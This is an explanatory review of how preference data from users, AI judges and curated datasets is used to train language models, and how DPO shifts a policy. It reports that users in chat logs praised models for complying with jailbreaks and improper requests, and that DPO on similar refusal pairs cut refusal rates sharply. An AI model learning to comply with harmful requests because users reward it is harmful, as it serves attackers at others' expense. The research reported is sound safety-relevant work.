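The large improvements came when the team ignored the ratings and trained the system to imitate the logged translations. In the most successful version, the system also wrote several translations of its own for each title and received a reward for overlap with the logged one. Using all the logged translations, only those with five stars, or a random selection made no significant difference, so the users' ratings added nothing measurable. The starting system had never seen a product title, and it learned from the tens of thousands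 in the log, which eBay's own production system had translated.

The implicit feedback came from searches. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and shows their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicks on one, the log stores the query with the title. The team removed records in which the translated query was the same as the original or had little in common with the product's title. This left 164,065 records, 15% of the original collection.

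They used the click to select the record and the query to calculate the reward. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura". This title contains one of the two query words, so its query recall is 0.5. Training rewarded the system for each word that matched the query, such as "candado". The team also trained the system to imitate the logged titles, since otherwise it would have learned to write only query words.

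Query recall rose from 45.96% to 68.12% on 2,000 test titles. Most of this gain again came from imitation, which reached 63.21% on the same log without the query reward. Adding the query reward raised recall by the last five points, while BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52. Those five points matter because they took recall above the logged translations' 65.33%, which imitation alone had not reached.

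The queries probably worked better than the star ratings because a shopper looking for a bicycle lock has a good reason to type the right word for it. A query also gives the system a specific word to use, and it can be used to score new translations as well as the logged one. But it measures only whether the title uses the shopper's words, and a title could contain every query word and still misdescribe the product. The tests were also all offline, so they do not show whether shoppers found products more easily.

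### Praise and complaints in chatbot conversations

A user's next message often contains a judgement of the model's last output. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such judgements in WildChat, whose users had free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people compare and vote on models. They read 109 conversations and labelled each user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to correct it, or asking for something that was missing. On the 54 or so conversations that two of them labelled, agreement was substantial (κ = 0.74 for positive, negative or none, and 0.60 for all six labels).

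Feedback of this sort is far more common than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 labelled messages from the fifth onwards contained some. In LMSYS, the figures were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Nearly all of this feedback was negative.

These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The LMSYS conversations were not a random sample, because they came from an earlier study whose annotators had picked out messages with feedback. Liu and colleagues also define feedback broadly. They count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first output fell short, but the user may have thought of the labels only after seeing the plot.

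To study more conversations, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback. On the 109 conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. They used this rather unreliable detector to collect 1,000 prompts from each dataset that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 chosen at random.

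In both datasets, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Liu and colleagues read these prompts and found that users often praised the model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, praise also followed the worst-written prompts, many of which were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). The user praises the model for going along and encourages it to continue. If a developer trains on that praise as a sign of quality, the model learns to comply with harmful requests. In WildChat, by contrast, praise followed the best prompts on average, perhaps because users were pleased to see a difficult, well-described task done properly.

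Complaints can mislead in the same way. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on WildChat conversations, checks for refusals because users may react badly even when refusing is correct. But refusals explain few complaints overall. Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 3% of outputs, and about as often before praise as before complaints. Their effect may be small on average but large for dangerous requests.

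Liu and colleagues then tested whether the feedback could improve two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. GPT-4o-mini wrote new outputs for 20,000 logged conversations, either from the user's request alone or from the request and the negative feedback, and they trained the models to imitate these outputs. For comparison, they trained other copies with KTO, which uses only the positive or negative mark. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-turn questions, and WildBench has longer and more precise requests from real users.

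| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New outputs, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New outputs, conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New outputs that take account of the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

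Much of the improvement, especially for Mistral, came from imitating GPT-4o-mini on random conversations, without any user feedback. This resembles the eBay result, where the improvement came from the logged translations, not the ratings. Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but considerably worse scores on WildBench than ignoring them.

One possible reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a summary and then complains that it has no dates. The revised summary includes dates, but the model is trained to produce it from the original request, which did not mention them. The model learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

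### Learning from follow-ups, rules and mouse movements

Two methods from 2026 use what users write next without reducing it to a positive or negative mark. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often correct itself once it has read the user's complaint. They therefore calculate the probability of each token in the logged output twice, once as usual and once with the follow-up message o added to the prompt x:

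A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here y_i is the token and y_<i is the tokens before it. If the follow-up makes the token less probable, A_i is negative and training lowers the token's probability. For example, a user asks for only YES or NO, and the model answers YES but adds a sentence of explanation. When the user's objection is added to the context, the extra words become less probable, while YES does not. If one of those words falls from a probability of 0.5 to 0.05, its A_i is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. The method doesn't need a reward model or a second output.

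The training set contained about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations in which users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. Qwen3-8B, an open model, improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares its outputs with another model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (37.9% to 46.1%) but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and programming prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, most of its gains were smaller, and its score on those difficult prompts fell slightly below its starting point.

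When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged outputs, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, its AlpacaEval score halved to 18.9%, so the improvement cannot come from copying a better model. They also show examples in which an unrelated follow-up, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, leaves A_i near zero. These examples are encouraging, but retraining on shuffled follow-ups would be a stronger test.

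The same method adapted a model to an individual's taste within 50 exchanges, and the adapted model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original. However, another language model simulated the user and judged the results. Real users are less consistent, and some are hostile. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

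Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, are more cautious about what users write. In their method, UNO, a language model turns each user's feedback into explicit revision rules. If someone complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and emphasise the practical consequences. The model then revises its output to follow these rules, and the revision and the original become a preference pair.

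UNO then groups similar requests and has the model predict the rules for each request without seeing the feedback. If the predictions are close to the users' actual rules, UNO trains a small add-on to the model on the preference pairs with DPO. If they differ widely, the feedback may be valuable new information or noise, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the two. UNO then trains a critic to comment on a draft, and the unchanged model revises the draft using the comments. This protects the model from bad feedback, but it also keeps the feedback that would teach the model most from being trained into it.

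In tests with feedback written by simulated users, UNO's cautious approach improved both models, while ordinary DPO on all the same pairs made them worse. On tasks with short inputs and long outputs, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 before training, 77.1 with UNO and 70.4 with DPO. On tasks with long inputs and short outputs, Microsoft's phi-4 scored 46.5, 52.6 and 32.6, respectively. UNO also did better than the alternatives on real WildChat logs, but the judge was WildReward, a model trained on users' reactions in WildChat, so it may share those users' biases. UNO's critic makes the system slower, with average running costs about 1.5 to 1.8 times those of the original model.

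Mouse movements and gaze can indicate users' preferences without requiring them to write a message. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded both while 59 paid workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice. In 695 of the tasks, the workers saw two outputs side by side and stated which they preferred. A reward model that read only the text predicted these choices 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. One that used the mouse and gaze data reached 64%, mainly because people tended to spend longer on the output they preferred and to read further into it. The 64% is probably too optimistic, because the team chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the test comparisons. Without this selection, it reached 61%.

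They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models with a variant of DPO, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the outputs on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions made from the text alone raised the scores by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that used mouse data raised them by 0.35. Adding gaze data from the webcam to the mouse data made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19. Training on the workers' stated preferences gave a gain of only 0.11, but it used a different variant of DPO that does not use the predictions' confidence, so this does not show that mouse movements are better evidence than a direct answer.

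Chang and colleagues also asked people to judge one of the models on 30 prompts. The human judges rated its outputs 0.38 points higher after training with mouse and gaze data, but 0.41 points lower after training with the text-only predictions. The AI judge had rated both versions 0.47 points higher. The human judges agreed only weakly with each other, and they did not rate the mouse-only version that had done best.

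The mouse data are informative partly because people have to scroll through long outputs, so the method may work less well for short ones. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and read large text in separate boxes, which is not how most people use a chatbot. This reward model can't score a new output until a person has read it, unlike an ordinary one. The workers had agreed to be recorded, but Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse and eye movements without asking.

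## How are datasets curated, and which records help training?

Paying people to judge outputs is expensive and users' reactions are hard to interpret, so many developers build records without asking a person about each output. They have an AI model judge the outputs, or they pair outputs so that one is very likely to be better than the other. Several of these datasets are public, and researchers have used them to test which records improve a model.

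### UltraFeedback and other AI-scored pairs

UltraFeedback, an open dataset from 2023, contains four outputs for each prompt, written by various language models and scored by GPT-4. According to Lambert, its makers formed pairs by taking the highest-scored output as the chosen one and a random lower-scored output as the rejected one. If the outputs score 4.5, 4, 3 and 2, the first is always the chosen output, but the gap between it and the rejected one may be 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, depending on chance. The other two outputs go unused.

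These pairs record GPT-4's preferences, which differ from people's. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. But AI judgements are cheap. Tülu 3's developers used a similar procedure for 271,000 prompts, with stronger models writing the outputs and GPT-4o scoring them. According to Geng and colleagues, the scoring cost about $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt. Lambert gives an example of a small contract for human judgements that cost fifty times as much.

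The same approach works for longer tasks. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer difficult questions by searching the web. The model attempted each task several times, and an AI judge scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and kept a pair only if the chosen attempt scored higher. DPO on the resulting 21,000 pairs improved the model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. It also required no live searches during training, which had cost about $350 for 50 steps when they tried reinforcement learning.

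### Pairs made by a rule

Some pairs don't need a judge, such as correct and incorrect solutions in mathematics. Choosing the solution with the correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, which may still contain errors. Pairs for instructions about form have a similar weakness. In Lambert's example of a poem with "g" at the start of every sentence, the poem written without that condition was also the worse poem. The policy therefore can't learn from this pair alone whether the chosen poem was preferred for meeting the condition or for being better written. Lambert nevertheless reports that pairs of this kind have led to meaningful improvements in following instructions and in mathematics.

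Geng and colleagues use an even simpler rule: they treat a larger model's output as better than that of a smaller model from the same family. For example, they take the chosen output from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the rejected one from the version with 1.5 billion. GPT-4o's judgments matched this rule on 80.5% of the pairs.

Businesses often have thousands of old replies to customers, but only one per customer, so they have no pairs to compare. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, Wang and Ge (2026) made pairs from hotels' replies to online reviews by using the hotel's reply as the chosen output and having GPT-4 write a worse one. Research on complaints suggests that guests who object to slow or inflexible procedures respond best to explanations and remedies, while those who object to rude staff respond best to apologies and attention. GPT-4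 therefore classified each complaint and wrote a reply with the wrong emphasis, such as a warm apology with little explanation for a guest angry about a slow check-in.

The hotels' own replies also included facts that weren't in the reviews. One motel, for example, told a guest that it had been fully booked and had no cheaper rooms left. A model that imitates such replies learns to invent details, so Wang and Ge had GPT-4 extract these facts and add them to the prompts.

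The reported win rate in human assessments was 71.8%. The pairs may not fully explain this result, because the method also replaced the usual KL penalty and presented the pairs in order from the largest contrast to the smallest. Humans wrote all the chosen replies and GPT-4 wrote all the rejected ones, so the policy may have partly learned to sound less like GPT-4.

Developers can build preference pairs from forum votes by taking two replies to the same question and marking the one with more votes as chosen and the other as rejected. However, earlier replies have more time to collect votes. Keeping only pairs in which the later reply has more votes removes this advantage, but a joke may still be chosen over an accurate answer.

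### Five open datasets under one training setup

Datasets are hard to compare when their makers test them on different models with different settings. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the same models on five open datasets with the same settings. The datasets were UltraFeedback; TuluDPO, which contains the Tülu 3 pairs; ORPO, a general mixture with many mathematics prompts; HelpSteer, which contains human judgements; and Code-Preference-Pairs, which covers only programming. The two main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. The table shows the models' average score on 14 benchmarks and their scores on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The last row is for a new mixture that Djuhera and colleagues selected from all five datasets.

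| Training data | Llama, average | Llama, MATH | Llama, HumanEval | Qwen, average | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference data | 50.1 | 12.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 72.7 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 22.7 | 67.2 | 59.6 | 43.1 | 80.5 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 20.4 | 64.6 | 58.5 | 41.9 | 78.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 18.8 | 61.6 | 58.4 | 39.2 | 76.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 14.9 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 37.7 | 76.3 |
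| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 15.1 | 70.7 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 84.5 |
| UltraMix | 56.0 | 23.6 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 82.3 |

TuluDPO gave the best results of the five datasets for both models. It is also by far the largest, so its lead may be partly due to the number of pairs as well as their quality. The programming pairs gave the best results on programming, but they lowered Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%. Qwen's score did not fall.

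Djuhera and colleagues then checked whether the chosen output in each pair was better by scoring both outputs with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, FsfairX scored the chosen output higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to recognise.

The reward model also makes mistakes, so its disagreement with 20–30% of the labels doesn't mean that 20–30% of them are wrong. Suppose 90% of the labels are right, the reward model picks the better output 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The labels and the reward model then agree on 74% of pairs, made up of the 72% where both are right and the 2% where both are wrong. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another at about the same rate, and many pairs contain two outputs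 of nearly equal quality. Djuhera and colleagues report similar results with another reward model, but two reward models can make the same errors.

### How UltraMix was selected

To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues first had Llama-3.3-70B rate every prompt for clarity and difficulty. They kept a pair if it met all of these conditions:

- The prompt was good or excellent and not very easy.
- FsfairX gave the chosen output a higher score than the rejected one.
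- The chosen output's score was above the lowest quarter for its dataset. For Code-Preference-Pairs it had to be in the top fifth, so that programming would not dominate.

Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. Training on them gave slightly better average scores than training on TuluDPO, but worse results on programming and following instructions. To address this, 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs that had passed only the check on the order of the two outputs were added, along with 3,000 information-request and reasoning pairs that had average prompts but high-scoring outputs.

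The final version of UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Training on UltraMix instead of TuluDPO raised scores by 2.1 points for Llama, 2.5 for Qwen, and 1.1 to 1.9 for six other models. Most of the benchmarks have right answers, so the improvement is not only in how the reward model that chose the pairs would score the responses. But Djuhera and colleagues decided what to add after seeing where the first version did badly, then tested the new version on the same benchmarks, so the advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

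Filtering by reward model also discards pairs in which the annotator noticed something the reward model missed. Benchmarks of this kind would not show this loss, even though the discarded pairs may contain exactly the information the reward model lacks.

### A better chosen output or a wider gap?

UltraMix changed the prompts, the outputs and the mix of tasks together, so it can't show which of them matters most. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied only the outputs in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, a reward model ranked five outputs from best to worst. They then used different combinations of these outputs to train Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Before this training, its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7.

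Improving the chosen output raised the score far more than worsening the rejected one. When the rejected output was always the worst, changing the chosen output from the second-worst to the best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen output was always the best, changing the rejected output from the second-best to the worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. But improving the chosen output also widened the gap between the two outputs. To separate these effects, Pan and colleagues built more datasets in which they controlled either the gap or the chosen outputs.

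| Change to the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen outputs, similar wide gap | 24.3 | 33.0 |
| Better chosen outputs, similar narrow gap | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| Wider gap, identical chosen outputs (higher quality) | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Wider gap, identical chosen outputs (slightly lower quality) | 28.4 | 29.2 |

Improving the chosen outputs added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap between chosen and rejected outputs added only 0.8 to 1.4. The two comparisons that tested a wider gap are the clearest, because only the rejected outputs changed. In the two that tested better chosen outputs, the rejected outputs also had to improve to keep the gap constant.

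Geng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same starting model. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two outputs even if both are worse than what it already writes. They first tested this on the number of bold headings, which is easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 5.9 per output. Training it to imitate outputs with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But DPO on pairs in which an output with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preferences reduced the number to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged.

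They then tested the hypothesis on general ability, using pairs from small models and the prompts from the Tülu 3 dataset. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen outputs | Average of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
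| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | various stronger models | 63.0 |

Training improved the model even when the chosen outputs came from a model 11 points weaker. The best of the three small-model datasets worked as well for training as the original Tülu 3 pairs. GPT-4o had rated the chosen outputs in the Tülu 3 pairs 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for those from Qwen 3B.

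Geng and colleagues also prove that this can happen in a much simpler case, a linear classifier that learns from the labels of two weaker classifiers. Represent each classifier by a direction θ, so that a smaller angle to the ideal direction means fewer mistakes. Preferring the labels of the better teacher, θ_c, to those of the worse one, θ_r, moves the student on average along

θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

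Both teachers may be far from the ideal direction, but the better one is closer to it, so the difference between them points partly towards it. That difference also includes some of the teachers' errors. In a problem with many dimensions, these errors seldom coincide with the student's, and they do little harm if training stops in time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy would improve a student with 80% accuracy. However, the proof assumes that the teachers are drawn at random. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share the student's mistakes.

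### Do the two conclusions conflict?

They conflict on whether the chosen outputs set a limit. Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a policy to become much better than its chosen outputs, but their own mathematics allows it. They show that a policy that minimises the DPO loss perfectly would be

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_chosen(y | x) / π_rejected(y | x)]^(1/β)

where π_chosen and π_rejected are the probabilities of an output among the chosen and the rejected outputs. Suppose half of a model's outputs name a source, compared with 30% of the chosen outputs and 20% of the rejected ones. With β = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of outputs with a source by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 and the weight of the others by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. About 63% of the new policy's outputs would then name a source, although the chosen outputs do so less often than the original model. With a more usual β of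 0.1, nearly all of them would. Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings shows this happening in practice.

The studies disagree about the size of the gap mostly because they tested different ranges. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score the outputs from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Pan and colleagues also expect widening the gap to stop helping at some point, and even their narrow gaps may have been past it. They measured gaps with a different reward model, so nobody can check this by comparing the numbers.

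The benefit of better chosen outputs may also level off. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of these outputs mattered when the model writing them was weaker than the model being trained, but hardly mattered once the writing model was as strong. Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen outputs may have been below this level, which would explain why replacing them helped so much. Geng and colleagues' evidence also has limits, since their widest gaps tended to involve the largest models writing chosen outputs, and they compared only the best dataset for each of those models.

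The choice of benchmark explains less than expected. In Pan and colleagues' study, raising the quality of the chosen outputs also improved general knowledge and instruction-following by a few points. Training on Geng and colleagues' pairs from Qwen 3B gave a score of 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.8 for the original Tülu 3 pairs.

To fit both sets of results, a developer can use chosen outputs about as good as the model's own and rejected outputs that are clearly worse. Training on pairs in which both outputs are high quality can make a model worse, as Geng and colleagues found when they paired outputs from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with outputs from Qwen models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. They suspect the model they trained got worse because DPO reduced the probability of both outputs, and both were much better than what it would have written.

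### Wrong labels, hard prompts and dataset size

Random errors in the labels partly cancel out, as they probably did in Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. If 80% of the labels are right and the errors are random, the average push towards the better output is roughly 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of what it would be with perfect labels. Geng and colleagues tested this by replacing the labels from their model-size rule with GPT-4o's. About a fifth of the labels changed, but the average result was 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own outputs to those of a smaller Llama, its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With all the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2 instead.

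Djuhera and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that misordered pairs harm training. Both findings can be right, because a filter that removes misordered pairs also removes many pairs whose outputs barely differ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats wrong labels and small differences as separate problems, since a correctly labeled pair can still differ too little to be useful. It describes methods that keep all the pairs but either give more weight to those with a large difference in reward or start with the easiest. Wang and Ge's ordering of hotel replies is a recent example of starting with the easiest pairs, while Zhou and colleagues discard ties.

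The evidence on prompt difficulty is weaker. Most prompts in the five open datasets are of medium or high difficulty. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that this helps, but they did not train on easy and hard prompts separately. They found that the chosen outputs for clearer prompts tend to have higher rewards. This may mean that models answer clear questions better, or only that the answers are easier for a reward model to assess.

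There is no simple rule for dataset size either. UltraMix beat a dataset with 80,000 more pairs, but its own first version improved when Djuhera and colleagues added 20,000. The last 3,000 of those pairs, less than 2% of the final dataset, raised Llama's average by 0.7 points and Qwen's by 0.4. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics pairs matters more than their share, because TuluDPO has a smaller share than ORPO but gave better results on MATH. But ORPO did better with both models on GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems. Settling the question would require training on random samples of different sizes from the same dataset, so that only the number of pairs changed.

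## How do preference pairs change a policy?

Most of the experiments on curated pairs used DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the older two-stage method of fitting a reward model and then training the policy against it.

### A reward model, then reinforcement learning

In the first stage, the developer fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, the developer puts the pairs aside and needs only prompts. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average reward of its own outputs, minus the KL penalty:

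J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

PPO has the policy write outputs, then raises the probability of those that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. It learns from these samples because text consists of whole tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts. Developers therefore can't directly calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the score, as they usually do when training a neural network. The expected score usually comes from the value model, another network that predicts the reward. Without such a baseline, the updates can vary so much that training becomes unstable. The developer therefore has to run four models (policy, reference, reward and value) and wait for the policy to write new text at every step.

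### Deriving DPO

DPO has the same objective J but reaches it without a reward model or any sampling. The derivation begins with the policy that maximises J for a given reward r:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* is the best policy because, for a single prompt, the objective J(π) equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

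Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The exponential, exp(reward/β), multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Dividing the results by their sum, Z = 2.79, gives new probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. With real text, the sum is over every possible output, so nobody can calculate Z.

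The next step avoids this problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

r_chosen − r_rejected = β log [π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

Call the right-hand side the margin, m. According to the Bradley–Terry model, judges prefer the chosen output with probability σ(m). DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of the unknown π* and minimises

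loss = −log σ(m)

over all pairs. This is the loss for a reward model, except that β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] has replaced the reward model's score. The developer needs only the probabilities that two models, the policy and the reference, give to stored text. If the model that wrote the outputs is not available as a reference, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning a model on the chosen outputs.

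### A pair worked through with β = 0.1

The reference model gives the chosen output a log-probability of −40 and the rejected output −38, so the rejected output is about seven times as likely. (An output of 40 tokens, each with a probability of about 37%, has a log-probability of −40.) The table shows the policy at two later points in training.

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Margin m | Modelled preference σ(m) | Loss |
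|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −40 | −38 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Earlier point | −39 | −41 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.51 |
| Later point | −42 | −50 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |

At the earlier point, the chosen output has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the margin is 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.4. At the later point, the chosen output has lost 2 and the rejected one has lost 12, so the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 12) = 1.0.

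The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

Training moves against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen output up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−m) sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.40 at the earlier point and 0.27 at the later one, and it approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

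In the two-stage method, β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. In DPO, it determines how far the policy must move to reach a given margin. For a modelled preference of 90%, the margin m must be about 2.2. With β = 0.5, the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one must become 9² = 81 times as high as under the reference model. With β = 0.1, they must become 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times as high. For two outputs of 100 tokens, this is a change of only about 25% per token, but it shows why a small β permits large changes.

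The DPO loss has no explicit KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* notes that the constraint enters only through the reference model. The two-stage method applies its penalty to outputs the current policy generates, while the DPO loss compares the policy with the reference only on outputs in the dataset.

### Where the lost probability goes

At the later point in the example, the loss is at its lowest, but the chosen output is only about a seventh as likely as it was at the start. The loss depends on how likely the chosen output is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

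The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so the probability that the pair loses must go to other outputs. This displacement is benign if those outputs are about as good as the chosen one, such as the same answer in different words. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse outputs.

Training a model with DPO to prefer one response to another can make the preferred response less likely, and the lost probability can go to responses that mean the same thing or the opposite. Both happened in a very small experiment in which a model read a statement, had to say in one token whether it agreed, and was trained on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Some of it went to a variant of "No" with a space in front, but some went to "Yes".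 When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the tokens that gained were other spellings of "yes".

They explain this geometrically. A language model stores a vector for each token, and a token becomes more probable when its vector points in the same direction as the one the model computes from the preceding text. Training on a one-token pair moves the computed vector along the difference between the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, presumably including their negative meaning, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remaining difference can point towards "Yes", so training can make "Yes" more probable.

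For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score:

CHES = h_chosen · h_rejected − ‖h_chosen‖²

The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is higher when a model represents the chosen and rejected outputs in a pair more similarly. It compares the two outputs using the sum of the vectors that the model computes at successive positions in each. "Unintentional Unalignment" tested the score by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each group with a different range of scores. The higher the scores in a group, the more the probability of its chosen outputs fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict the effect.

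The problem becomes serious when developers train a model to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most such requests and had each write two outputs for each unsafe prompt. An AI judge marked refusals as better than compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both outputs were refusals, so most training pairs contrasted two similar responses, like "No" and "Never". After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on other prompts.

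They then tested three remedies:

- **Adding imitation.** An extra term in the loss rewards a high probability for the chosen output. This prevented the fall in refusals.
- **Filtering.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This raised the refusal rate by more than the imitation term did. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again.
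- **Different pairs.** They used outputs that various models had written and people had labelled. The chosen outputs became more likely, and refusals did not fall.

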